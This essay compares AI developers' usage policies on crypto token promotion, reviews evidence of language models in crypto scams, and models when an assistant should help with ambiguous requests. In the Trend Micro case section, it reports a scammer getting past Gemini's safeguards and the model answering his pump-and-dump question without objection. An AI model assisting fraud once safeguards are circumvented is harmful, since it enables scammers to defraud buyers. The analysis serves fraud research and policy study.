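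OpenAI also bans "real money gambling" without defining it. Its other rules suggest that the ban doesn't extend to memecoins just because many people call them gambling. If it did, the policy would forbid even the joke version of OTTER. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) put crypto and gambling under separate headings and describe gambling as services for placing wagers, such as online casinos and sportsbooks. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) define it more broadly, to include wagering on uncertain outcomes. Buying shares could fit that definition too, yet OpenAI may approve ads for brokerages. A token that paid a daily prize to a randomly chosen holder would be much closer to gambling than a coin that people only trade.

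Two narrower rules could also affect a launch. One forbids using a person's likeness without consent in a way that could confuse people about what is authentic. That would cover a fake video of a celebrity praising OTTER. The other forbids offering AI tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. A bot that told each member of OTTER's Telegram group how much to invest might break this second rule.

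OpenAI used to restrict the type of product as well as its purpose. According to the change log in its policy, it clarified in February 2021 that customers weren't allowed to build tweet and Instagram generators. An app that wrote token launch posts would probably have broken that rule even if every post was honest. Developers also had to register their applications until November 2022, when OpenAI switched to checking for violations automatically and manually.

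### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic announced its current policy on 8 October 2026, according to Teknofilo's *Anthropic prohíbe tratar con crueldad a Claude* (2026). The policy took effect on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026).

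Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much more detailed than OpenAI's. It bans producing content for fraudulent schemes and scams, promoting deceptive products, and creating malicious code. A new section on deceptive campaigns bans sock puppets (accounts that pose as independent people), fake reviews and astroturfing (faking public support). It also bans building or selling tools for these purposes, so a company couldn't use Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to develop a bot that floods chat groups with messages from fake OTTER fans.

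The new section mostly gathers rules that Anthropic already had, which Teknofilo reports were spread across the parts of the policy on elections, fraud, privacy and misinformation. Teknofilo also reports that commercial firms were among those Anthropic had caught trying to run fake-account networks. The useful change for tokens is that the section covers deceptive activity "whether political or commercial", according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Hindustan Times. A promoter therefore can't argue that the rules on fake support apply only to elections.

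Anthropic also bans several other practices familiar from token promotion. Someone who sets up five review sites that all recommend OTTER and presents them as unconnected breaks the rule on networks of supposedly independent outlets. Doing this to get search engines or chatbots to repeat the recommendation breaks another rule. It is slightly less clear whether secretly paying an influencer is banned. Anthropic prohibits hiding who sponsored a message meant to influence public opinion, officials or "other decision-makers", but doesn't say whether that last group includes a person deciding to buy a coin. The ban on deceptive practices may cover the payment anyway.

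Anthropic mentions digital assets only once, in its rules on high-risk uses. Anyone who uses Claude to give someone individual advice to buy, sell or hold particular investments, including digital assets, must have a qualified person review the advice first and must tell the recipient that AI helped produce it. The investment bot in OTTER's Telegram group would need this review. A public launch post wouldn't, because it isn't tailored to anyone. General explanations of how investing works are exempt.

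Anthropic states that its rules don't ban any industry outright, so launching a memecoin isn't a violation in itself. But the policy bans breaking any law that applies where the user is, which makes it stricter than its section on fraud suggests. For example, a UK promoter whose launch post needed an authorised firm's approval would violate the policy by using Claude to publish it without that approval, even if the post was true.

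### From multi-level marketing to pyramid schemes

In multi-level marketing, people sell a product and also earn money from the sales of those they recruit. It can be legal in the US if the income comes mainly from sales to real customers. In a pyramid scheme, which is illegal, the income comes mainly from recruitment.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned multi-level marketing and pyramid schemes by name from 15 September 2023. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June 2024, still named both but grouped them with "other deceptive business models" that use high-pressure selling or exploit participants. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced another revision. The present policy no longer mentions multi-level marketing. It lists pyramid schemes, along with predatory lending and abusive debt collection, as examples of deceptive or abusive practices that exploit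 people.

The change matters for a token with a referral programme. Suppose OTTER's creator pays each holder 5% of whatever their recruits buy, and 2% of whatever those recruits' recruits buy. In 2023 Anthropic could have rejected this simply because it was multi-level marketing. Now it would have to decide whether the programme is a pyramid scheme or exploits people in some other way. It would probably reach the same answer, because OTTER's only customers are the people recruited to hold it.

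Unlike a participant in a pyramid scheme, a holder of ordinary OTTER earns nothing for recruiting others. He gets whatever the pool pays when he sells, whether or not he brought in the next buyers. Critics sometimes call every memecoin a pyramid scheme because early buyers profit only if others buy later, but a ban on everything in which early buyers profit from later ones would also cover gold and paintings.

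Anthropic also dropped its gambling rule. Under the 2023 policy, users could not "gamble or bet on sports", but the 2024 and 2026 versions don't mention gambling. A Claude user with a lottery token would still have to obey gambling law, but wouldn't have to work out what Anthropic means by gambling.

### Google, xAI and open-weight models

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, dated 17 December 2024, bans frauds, scams and "other deceptive actions", along with spam and malware. It also bans misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas, including finance, when they are intended to deceive. That would apply to a white paper that invents a former bank executive for OTTER's team. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, so a novelist could ask for the same white paper as part of a story about a scam.

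xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), from the company behind the assistant Grok, dealt with fraud in a single line against "defrauding, defaming, scamming, or spamming". It also told users not to mislead people about the source of the model's output. The company now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August 2026, keeps the line on fraud and adds bans on creating fake accounts and on falsifying or seriously misrepresenting endorsements.

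SpaceXSI also has the clause that comes closest to financial regulation. It forbids operating in a regulated industry without following the rules, and gives as an example using the service to "unlawfully buy or sell securities" or to give or receive advice about securities, commodities or other financial products. It isn't clear whether "unlawfully" also applies to the advice. If it doesn't, asking Grok whether to buy OTTER could be a violation. It is more natural to read the clause as covering only unlawful advice, because the advice is listed as an example of breaking an industry's rules.

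Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, set rules through a licence. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1, released in 2024, bans using the model for fraud, spam or false online engagement such as fake reviews. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a collection of open medical models, bans generating content for scams and practising a financial profession without a licence, though people are unlikely to use these models to promote tokens.

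Other open-weight models have no such rules. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use the model. A promoter who uses R1 on his own computer to write false posts may be committing fraud but isn't breaking the licence.

### Five requests compared

Suppose OTTER's creator asks for five things:

- An announcement that says OTTER is live, is an otter and does nothing.
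- A white paper for the version with a game, based on his notes.
- A post predicting that OTTER's price will rise tenfold by Friday.
- Forty invented fans, each with a biography and a week of posts, for him to run as separate accounts.
- A contract that stops everyone except him from selling, written so that buyers won't notice.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
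| Joke announcement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| White paper | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Price prediction | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Forty fan accounts | Banned as deceit and spam | Banned by name as sock puppets | Banned as deception and spam | Banned by name as fake accounts | Banned as false engagement |
| Contract with a hidden sale block | Banned as fraud | Banned as fraud | Banned as fraud | Banned as fraud | Banned as fraud |

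These are interpretations of the published policies, since the companies haven't ruled on these five examples. The policies agree on all of them, although they differ in length and detail.

The joke announcement about the otter is allowed because it contains no false statement. It could still be a problem in the UK if the creator publishes it in the course of business. Under SpaceXSI's policy, people should also be transparent about their use of AI, though the company probably wouldn't enforce that against a joke.

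It's unclear whether the policies allow an assistant to help with the white paper, because that depends on facts that aren't in the request. The fraud rules apply if the team has no programmers and the creator knows it, but not if the team exists and plans to build the game. Even a completely truthful white paper might help to sell an unregistered security, which would breach the rules against illegal activity. The creator may not know whether his sale needs registration, and an assistant with only his notes won't know either.

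The price prediction is difficult to judge because the policies don't explain when an optimistic prediction becomes deceptive. If OTTER's pool holds 400 SOL, new buyers would have to add about 865 SOL for the price to rise tenfold. A creator who writes "OTTER could go 10x" is expressing a hope, but one who writes that it will certainly do so by Friday is claiming to know that someone will spend those 865 SOL. OpenAI's ad policies give guaranteed returns as an example of a fraudulent or implausible offer, but its usage policies don't give examples. Anthropic's requirement for qualified review doesn't help because the post isn't addressed to a particular person.

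All the policies ban the forty fan accounts, but a specific rule is harder for the promoter to dispute. Anthropic bans fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held", so he couldn't defend the posts as honest by saying he believes OTTER is a good coin. They would still make one person's opinion look like the opinion of forty. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy*, a help page for people who let Claude operate software for them, also bans artificial engagement through likes or comments.

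The policies ban the contract that secretly blocks buyers from selling because its purpose is to trap their money. Google's educational exception could cover a security teacher who wants the same code for a class. The other policies would probably allow this too if nobody sold the token to the public, since the teacher wouldn't be defrauding anyone.

### Tokens in OpenAI's shopping and ads

ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, also helps people find products and connects them with merchants. OpenAI's commerce policies, updated on 29 September 2026, exclude "crypto and nfts", including sales, mining and staking (locking up tokens to earn more), from these shopping features. OpenAI says it excludes them because payment networks and financial partners commonly restrict them. The same list includes debt relief, bail bonds, timeshares and cruise tickets, so being on it doesn't mean a product is fraudulent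 or disreputable.

OpenAI separately excludes in-game currency, so calling the OTTER token an item in its game wouldn't get around this rule. OpenAI also excludes services that sell followers, likes or views, which some promoters buy to make a coin look popular.

OpenAI's ad policies, updated on 20 November 2026, have a similar effect because they list the kinds of financial ads OpenAI may accept. The ten categories include deposit accounts, credit cards, insurance, mortgages and brokerages, but not tokens. OpenAI considers financial ads case by case, and only from approved advertisers in the US unless it makes an exception. It also disallows ads for alternative investments, such as bullion, so accepting memecoin ads would seem inconsistent. The policies don't address whether a crypto exchange could qualify as a brokerage.

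Even if OpenAI accepted ads for tokens, many launches would fail its other requirements. Advertisers must identify themselves truthfully and provide a website or public profile that OpenAI can review, and they may have to prove they hold a licence. Ads can't link directly to a chat group, which is where many memecoin promoters send potential buyers.

### Why a company may refuse to carry what it will help write

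OpenAI's rules allow OTTER's creator to use ChatGPT to write an honest launch post, but not to run the same post as a paid ad in ChatGPT. Google treated ads and writing tools differently before there were AI assistants. In 2018 it stopped accepting ads for initial coin offerings but still let people draft white papers for them in Google Docs.

A company that runs an ad takes the promoter's money to show his message to its own users, who may assume it has checked him. OpenAI cites user trust and brand safety as its reasons for holding ads to stricter standards than ordinary use. When a token's creator instead publishes an AI-assisted post on X, readers see his name and usually don't know which program helped him write it.

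Legally, a company that shows a token promotion to people in the UK may itself be communicating it, and could then need to follow the promotion rules. A company that only drafts the promotion is less directly involved, though it could still face questions about whether it assisted a fraud it knew about.

Payment networks' restrictions on crypto create a further problem for shopping. OpenAI doesn't explain the reason for these restrictions, but disputed charges are a likely one. A customer who buys OTTER by card and watches the price collapse can ask the bank to reverse the payment. Nobody can reverse the token transfer on the blockchain, so the merchant or its bank may lose both the token and the money.

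A blanket rule also does less damage in advertising than in writing help. If OpenAI rejects an ad for an honest token, the token's creator can advertise elsewhere. A blanket ban on writing about tokens would affect journalists, lawyers, students, and buyers who want a white paper explained before they spend money. It would also stop a person from drafting a warning about OTTER.

Critics could still object that this arrangement protects OpenAI's users and business partners more than token buyers, since a misleading post can do as much harm on X as in ChatGPT. But excluding tokens from shopping doesn't show that OpenAI thinks writing about them is wrong. It also excludes cruise tickets, and that doesn't mean it disapproves of travel brochures. The ad policies are slightly better evidence of concern about buyers, because OpenAI ties them to user trust.

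### How developers enforce their policies

Advertising rules are the easiest to enforce because OpenAI can check an ad before anyone sees it. OpenAI says that software reviews the advertiser, the ad's text and images, and the linked page, and passes some decisions to human reviewers. Ads that its systems can't evaluate don't run. OpenAI keeps monitoring approved ads and can remove them or suspend the advertiser.

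An assistant's text doesn't go through a comparable review before publication. The user can copy it to another site within seconds, and the developer may not learn where it was posted or whether the token existed. Closing the user's account later doesn't remove the posts.

The main sanction for breaking a usage policy is loss of access:

- **OpenAI** may withhold access, and users can appeal if they think it made a mistake.
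- **Anthropic** may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts.
- **Google** notifies users when it confirms a violation, according to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page that also warns of consequences for repeated violations.
- **SpaceXSI** may act against an account, up to closing it.

Developers use these powers against fraud. For example, Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers. The policies don't include figures on how many people have lost access over tokens, so a promoter can't tell from them how likely he is to be caught.

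A refusal by the assistant doesn't prove a violation, since Anthropic says its automatic safeguards may block an output even when the user has broken no rule. A model may also write a post that breaks the rules without detecting that its claims are false. The usage policies set out what customers may do, while the developers' separate documents on model behaviour guide the assistant when a customer's intent is unclear.

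Enforcement is weakest for open-weight models. Meta can withdraw a promoter's right to use Llama 3.1 and could sue, but it has no account to close if the model runs on the promoter's own computer. It would first have to discover that the promoter had used Llama, and a launch post rarely shows which model wrote it.

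## What evidence is there that language models are used in crypto scams?

Investigators have caught crypto scammers using language models to write posts, translate messages and answer buyers' questions. Few of these scammers were launching tokens. Most impersonated existing companies, or befriended their victims and talked them into fake investments. The best evidence comes from cases where investigators could read what the scammer had typed to the model.

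### The "Patriot Bait" files

In May 2026, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found the servers of a Russian-speaking scammer who had left his working files exposed. The files included his instructions to Gemini, Google's language model, which are more direct evidence of model use than the style of a post.

According to Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, a man ran a Telegram channel in the voice of an American patriot and veteran, aimed at followers of the QAnon conspiracy movement. He opened the channel in February 2021 and at first mostly forwarded other people's promotions of fraudulent tokens. Later he posted links to news stories. In September 2025 he began using AI, first for images and then for posts. His scripts gave Gemini a news story, told it to find a "hidden angle", and had it rewrite the story in the channel's style. He could approve each draft or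 let the system publish without him. After the system's first night, he complained to Gemini that it had posted every 20 minutes and that Russian slang was slipping into the English. Gemini then wrote a schedule that imitated an American's waking hours.

He also built a chatbot on a service called Venice.ai and presented it as a terminal of a secret financial system that many QAnon followers believe in. Users got three questions a day and earned more by recruiting others. He asked Gemini how much he could make from one pump-and-dump once the chatbot had 5,000 active users. He had already got around Gemini's safeguards, and its reply contained no objection.

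The scheme earned him little. The chatbot was broken when Trend Micro examined it. He announced a sale of a token called HYPE on the Stellar blockchain, but the ledger showed that the sale was disrupted before it raised any meaningful money. Trend Micro doesn't say whether Gemini wrote the HYPE announcement. He also offered subscribers a fake wallet program that gave him control of their computers, and he emptied at least one person's crypto wallet, though Trend Micro doesn't say how much he took.

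The channel had about 17,000 subscribers. Trend Micro attributes this audience to his use of AI, but the channel was more than four years old when he started using it, and the company doesn't say how many people joined afterwards. The files are better evidence that Gemini saved him work. It wrote fluent English for a man who had trouble keeping Russian out of his posts, and it fixed his code.

### The Google Coin chatbot

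Malwarebytes' *Scammers use fake “Gemini” AI chatbot to sell fake “Google Coin”* (2026) describes a scam closer to a token launch. A website claimed to sell a new Google coin, though Google has no coin. When the researchers asked the site's chatbot, which introduced itself as Gemini, whether buying 100 coins would make them rich, it replied that their $395 would be worth $2,755 once the coin was listed. It wouldn't name a company, regulator or auditor, or accept that the project could be a scam. It referred harder questions to an unnamed "manager".

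The researchers learned this by talking to the chatbot on the live site. Their conversation is good evidence of what the bot told buyers, but it doesn't show which model the bot used or who built it. The operator could have used a commercial service or an open-weight model, and some answers may have been written in advance.

Malwarebytes doesn't report how many people paid or how much they lost. The site claimed to have sold 9.9 million coins, which would be about $39 million at the advertised price, but Malwarebytes treats that claim as part of the sales pressure. Malwarebytes published several of the scheme's wallet addresses, so someone could check them for payments.

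Buyers sent Bitcoin and then saw their new coins on a "Google-Chain" that doesn't exist. There was probably no token, and so no smart contract or liquidity pool. The fraud consisted of a website and a sales pitch, both of which a language model can produce.

### ChatGPT in a Cambodian scam network

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that, after investigating a lead from WhatsApp, the company banned a network of ChatGPT accounts very likely based in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to create dating profiles and fake investment experts, write and translate messages to their targets, and forge documents. One scammer used it to make a fake crypto trading screen.

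In one of the network's schemes, a type often called pig butchering, a scammer posed as a romantic partner to gain someone's trust and then suggested investing in crypto or gold. Scammers can use a fake trading screen to show the victim profits that don't exist. The network also promised "risk-free" returns, offered fake gambling bonuses and impersonated the police. OpenAI doesn't mention a new token in any of these schemes.

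OpenAI had the accounts' conversations, which were strong evidence of how the scammers used ChatGPT, but it knew much less about the harm. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, judging by the scammers' own messages. Some conversations mentioned individuals losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify those claims, and the total loss is unknown.

AI developers see only the accounts on their own services and choose which investigations to publish. The number of published investigations therefore doesn't measure how often crypto scammers use language models, and the investigations miss scammers who use open-weight models.

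### Phrases that models left on scam sites

Some scammers revealed that they used language models by publishing the output without reading it. *Loose-lipped neural networks and lazy scammers*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, collects early examples. A page imitating the exchange Crypto.com included an apology that, as an "AI language model", it couldn't supply articles on demand. A page imitating another exchange contained model output requesting better keywords in its hidden description for search engines. Researchers found fox8, a network of fake Twitter accounts that promoted crypto sites, through the same kind of mistake.

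A few pages included the model's knowledge cutoff date. These dates ranged from September 2021 to January 2023 and helped Kaspersky estimate when the scammers had produced the text.

A language model's apology left in a page's text is close to proof that a model wrote at least part of the page. Kaspersky also looked for words that models overuse, such as "delve", but warned that these don't prove anything on their own. Both methods miss scammers who edit their text, and Kaspersky expected them to become less useful as models improved. The crypto pages it described imitated existing exchanges, wallets and platforms, and none sold a new token. Kaspersky didn't estimate how many people the pages deceived.

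### Chainalysis's comparison of scam revenues

Case reports can't show whether scammers earn more with AI. Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, has tried to measure this by finding scams that paid AI vendors on a blockchain. Its head of cyber threat intelligence, Jacqueline Burns Koven, presented the results to a US Senate committee in January 2026. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, gives these figures:

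| | Scams with a visible payment to an AI vendor | Scams without one |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

She concludes that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the difference AI makes as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them".

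But Chainalysis compared different operations, not the same operation with and without AI, and larger operations are more likely to buy specialised tools. Suppose there are 1,000 scams and AI has no effect on them. A hundred large operations take $5 million each, and 900 small ones take $500,000 each. Sixty of the large ones and 40 of the small ones pay an AI vendor.

| | Large scams | Small scams | Average revenue |
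|---|---|---|---|
| Paid an AI vendor | 60 | 40 | $3.2 million |
| Did not pay one | 40 | 860 | $700,000 |

The averages are almost the same as Chainalysis's, even though AI didn't increase anyone's earnings in this example. Because the numbers are invented, they show only that a gap of this size can arise from differences between the scammers who buy AI tools and those who don't, not that AI is useless to scammers.

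Chainalysis's other comparisons suggest that a scam's size greatly affects these figures. By the same kind of measure, scams that bought phishing kits (ready-made fake websites and messages) were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. People running large scams probably buy fake profiles in bulk because they need a lot of them. The profiles alone are unlikely to multiply the income of an otherwise identical scam by 238.

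The payments also don't show what the scammers bought, because the vendors sell both language models and tools for making deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), such as face-swapping software. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) describes one vendor that charged about $3,000 for a year's deepfake package. At the median revenues in Chainalysis's data, a scam in the first group would earn that much in less than a day, and one in the second group in almost six days. A scammer who bought the package could pass as someone else on a video call, but would still have to write his own messages or get a language model elsewhere.

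The comparison could also understate AI's effect. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see. A scammer who pays for ChatGPT by card is therefore counted as having no link to AI. The Patriot Bait operator, who used Gemini through what were probably stolen access keys, would be too. If AI does raise revenue, putting these people in the comparison group hides some of the difference.

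The figures also give little support to the claim that AI makes scams more persuasive. The scams linked to AI vendors received nine times as many transfers a day and had about nine times the median daily revenue, which suggests that a typical payment was about the same size. This is only a rough check, because it mixes an average with a median. Chainalysis would need to know how many people the scammers approached to tell whether they persuaded a larger share, and a blockchain doesn't record that.

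A better test would follow scams from before they first paid an AI vendor until some months afterwards, and compare them with scams of similar size and growth that never paid one. Blockchains record the date of every payment, so Chainalysis could try this. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tracing and fraud-prevention services.

### TRM Labs' growth figures

TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, says in *How AI is Changing the Scale and Speed of Crypto Fraud* that it saw a "roughly 500% increase" in AI-enabled scam activity over a year, to about six times the earlier level. TRM doesn't say whether it counted scams, complaints or dollars, or what made a scam "AI-enabled". It also doesn't give the starting level, so the claim would fit an increase from 1% of scams to 6% or from 10% to 60%.

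According to TRM Labs' August 2026 index, mentions of AI in scam reports had risen about 25-fold since 2022, but many came from victims who had used ChatGPT or a similar tool to look into a scam they had already encountered. When TRM counted only reports in which AI was part of the scam, the increase was about 13-fold.

Even that count includes scams that merely advertise AI. TRM found that 17% of crypto scams with active websites claimed to sell AI products, such as trading bots. A scammer can sell a nonexistent trading bot without using a language model. The starting year also makes the growth look dramatic, because ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and few people would have mentioned AI in a complaint before then. But victims often don't know that a model wrote the messages they received, so TRM considers its count a minimum.

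TRM also scores scams on AI adoption, based on how common AI use is, how many stages of the crime involve it and how advanced it is. TRM's experts estimate any of these that they can't measure directly. The score summarizes informed opinion and doesn't show how much money AI brought in.

### Two very different estimates of AI's share

Malwarebytes cites a Chainalysis estimate that roughly 60% of the money flowing into crypto scam wallets was tied to scammers who use AI tools. The FBI's figures suggest a much smaller share. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, people reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams in 2025, and the FBI attributed $632 million of that (about 7%) to scams that used AI.

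The two figures measure different things. The 60% covers all the money that goes to scammers who use AI, even if a victim never saw anything a model produced. The FBI's figure is based on victims' reports, and the FBI said it might be too low. That figure also includes investment scams that don't involve crypto.

The total amount of crypto fraud is uncertain too. Chainalysis had found at least $14 billion for 2025 by January 2026 and expected the figure to pass $17 billion. TRM Labs put the year's total at about $35 billion in *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*, but at about $30 billion in its article on AI and fraud. Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that companies that trace crypto report only what they can prove with more than 99% accuracy, so they miss many crimes. Because the two companies' totals differ by about a factor of two,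 their estimates of AI's contribution can't be very precise.

### Measuring AI-written white papers and token sites

There appears to be no published study of how many white papers or token websites a language model wrote. *Legal NLP Meets MiCAR* (2023), a paper on analysing white papers by computer, found that most studies of this kind were attempts to predict how much money a token sale would raise. It also describes an analysis in which 19% of white papers for initial coin offerings closely resembled earlier ones. Even before they had language models, promoters could evidently produce a white paper with little effort by copying.

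Researchers have measured AI text in other financial writing. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 32,516 investment analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024, and it flagged 105 (0.3%). A detector that wrongly flagged 0.3% of human-written reports would flag about as many even if none contained AI text.

Someone could do the same with the websites in a memecoin dataset such as *MemeChain*, if copies of the pages exist. They would need to compare fraudulent tokens with honest ones, because if a model had written half the text on each kind of site, the result would show only that people who launch tokens often use AI.

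Scam messages are harder to study because they are so short. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam texts that people posted on Reddit, found that more than 95% resembled other messages in meaning but not in sentence structure. Scammers could produce that variety by using a language model or by rewriting a script themselves. The researchers couldn't tell which messages a model had written or estimate how much influence models had.

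### How little of this concerns token launches

| Evidence | What the scammers offered or imitated | Was a new token for sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | A patriot's channel, a fake wallet and HYPE | Yes, but the sale stopped early |
| Malwarebytes | A coin from Google | Yes, though the token probably didn't exist |
| OpenAI | Romance, investments, gambling, police fines | None reported |
| Securelist | Existing exchanges, wallets and platforms | No |
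| Burns Koven | Crypto scams of all kinds | Not counted separately |
| TRM Labs | Crypto scams of all kinds | Not counted separately |

None of these sources documents a rug pull in which buyers lost a known amount after reading a white paper or launch post written by a model. TRM Labs mentions fake endorsements of token launches as one use of AI, but doesn't describe a case. The Florida man who sold a fake celebrity endorsement deceived the people launching the coin, not its buyers. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) describes a person who lost about $2,500 because trading code that ChatGPT wrote for Pump.fun sent his wallet's key to a thief.

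Dishonest promoters may well use assistants to write their launch posts, since so many other people use them for routine writing, but investigators have less reason to look for this than for AI use in larger frauds. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* reports that Americans sent the FBI 181,565 complaints about crypto fraud in 2025 and lost more than $11 billion, or about $61,000 per complaint. In the Telegram schemes that sold people tokens they couldn't resell, the average loss was $111. Few people would report a loss that small to the FBI or ask who wrote the sales post.

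## Can an assistant tell an honest launch from a fraudulent one?

An assistant can't tell an honest launch from a fraudulent one if both creators ask for the same thing. Suppose two people each ask it to "write a launch announcement for my token OTTER." One is a student who finds otters funny. The other holds 100 million tokens in wallets that nobody connects with him and plans to sell them once buyers arrive. Their requests are identical, so the assistant will give both much the same answer.

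According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and it rarely knows what a user intends or will do with the answer. Given a request with no other context, the best it can do is assume the base rate of fraud, which is the share of people sending such requests who are fraudsters.

### How much a telling detail changes the estimate

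Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate:

odds of fraud with the detail = odds without it × (share of fraudsters who include the detail ÷ share of honest people who include it)

Suppose 20 of every 100 people who ask for an announcement are fraudsters, so the odds of fraud are 20 to 80. Fraudsters and honest people are equally likely to send the plain sentence, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and the estimated chance of fraud stays at 20%.

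Now suppose some people also ask the assistant to avoid saying who holds the supply. Half of the fraudsters (10 people) and one in twenty of the honest creators (4 people) do this. A fraudster is therefore ten times as likely as an honest creator to make the request, and 10 of the 14 people who make it are frauds, which is 71%. The other ten fraudsters are among the 86 people who don't make it, so the estimate for that group falls only to about 12%.

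These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real base rate for requests. In the earlier example of 100 creators, the fraudulent share of requests was 7% or 64%, depending on whether the frauds reused their templates. The same detail leads to very different estimates from those starting points:

| Base rate | Estimate after a detail ten times likelier from a fraudster |
|---|---|
| 7% | 43% |
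| 20% | 71% |
| 64% | 95% |

Two such details would raise the 20% to 96% if they were independent, but they often aren't. Someone who wants to hide who holds the supply may also want to hide when he can sell, for the same reason, so the second request adds less evidence than the first.

Many things that look suspicious in other businesses are weak evidence of fraud in a memecoin launch. Honest creators also stay anonymous, launch in a hurry and write that the coin is "going to the moon". If they do these things as often as fraudsters do, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the assistant shouldn't change its estimate of the chance of fraud.

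### When helping does more good than harm

Even a good estimate of the probability of fraud doesn't settle whether to help. That also depends on what the help is worth to honest people and what it adds to a fraud. An assistant that answers everyone who sends the same words in the same way should help when

(1 − p) × B > p × u × H

Here *p* is the share of senders who are fraudsters, *B* is the benefit to an honest sender, and *H* is what buyers lose in a fraud. The counterfactual uplift, *u*, is the share of that loss the fraudster could not have caused without the assistant's help.

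Suppose help with the announcement saves an honest creator $20 worth of time, and a typical fraud costs buyers $5,000. A fraudster can write a short post himself or copy one from another coin, so suppose the assistant's version adds only 0.5%, or $25, to what he takes.

By contrast, someone might ask, before OTTER exists, for ten testimonials from holders who have doubled their money. Every testimonial would be false, whoever asked. A few people might want them as placeholder text for a website design, but they could use obvious dummy text instead. Suppose that 10% of the people asking have a harmless use like this, and that fake testimonials add 2% to what a fraudster takes.

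| | Launch announcement | Ten fake testimonials |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent senders (*p*) | 20% | 90% |
| Benefit to an honest sender (*B*) | $20 | $5 |
| Buyers' loss in a fraud (*H*) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Share of the loss that the help adds (*u*) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Benefit, averaged over all senders | $16 | $0.50 |
| Added harm, averaged over all senders | $5 | $90 |

The assistant should write the announcement and decline the testimonials. The decision to decline the testimonials doesn't depend much on how many of the people asking for them are fraudsters. Even if only 20% were, the benefit of writing them would be $4 and the added harm $20.

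The result for the announcement is less certain. At a base rate of 64%, the added harm would be $16 and the benefit about $7, so the assistant should decline. At 20%, it should also decline if its help added more than 1.6% to a fraudster's takings, which nobody has measured either. The telling detail in the previous example would also mean declining, since at a 71% chance of fraud the harm is about three times the benefit.

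The rule gives a dollar taken from a buyer the same weight as a dollar's worth of an honest creator's time. Someone who thinks theft is worse than inconvenience can give the buyer's loss more weight, which would make the decision about the announcement closer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models about intent

Anthropic recommends a similar rule in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the values and character it wants the model to have. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might send a message and ask what response would be best for the whole group. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse them. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the harm is small or the benefit is large.

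Anthropic also asks Claude to consider how severe the harm is, how much its help adds to what is freely available, and whether the people at risk have consented. The two OTTER creators differ on consent, because buyers can't accept the risk of a holding they don't know about. But the constitution doesn't give a base rate of fraud for token launches, so two people could apply it carefully and still disagree about the announcement if one believes 7% of the requests are fraudulent and the other believes 64% are.

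OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The latest version came out on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organised around five values, and OpenAI treats one of them, faithfulness to human intent, as the foundation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), this means understanding what users want and value, not following their instructions literally.

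That value is a poor guide for the second OTTER creator, because he wants the buyers' money. The limits come from other parts of the Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Another value, care, includes attention to the people those actions affect, and OTTER's buyers would be among them.

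OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec also had a rule on crime, which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* as "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior." Under that rule, if a user reveals an illegal purpose, the model should withhold even help it would normally give. So it should not write the announcement for an OTTER creator who mentions his plan to dump hidden tokens on buyers, although it can write the same announcement for the student.

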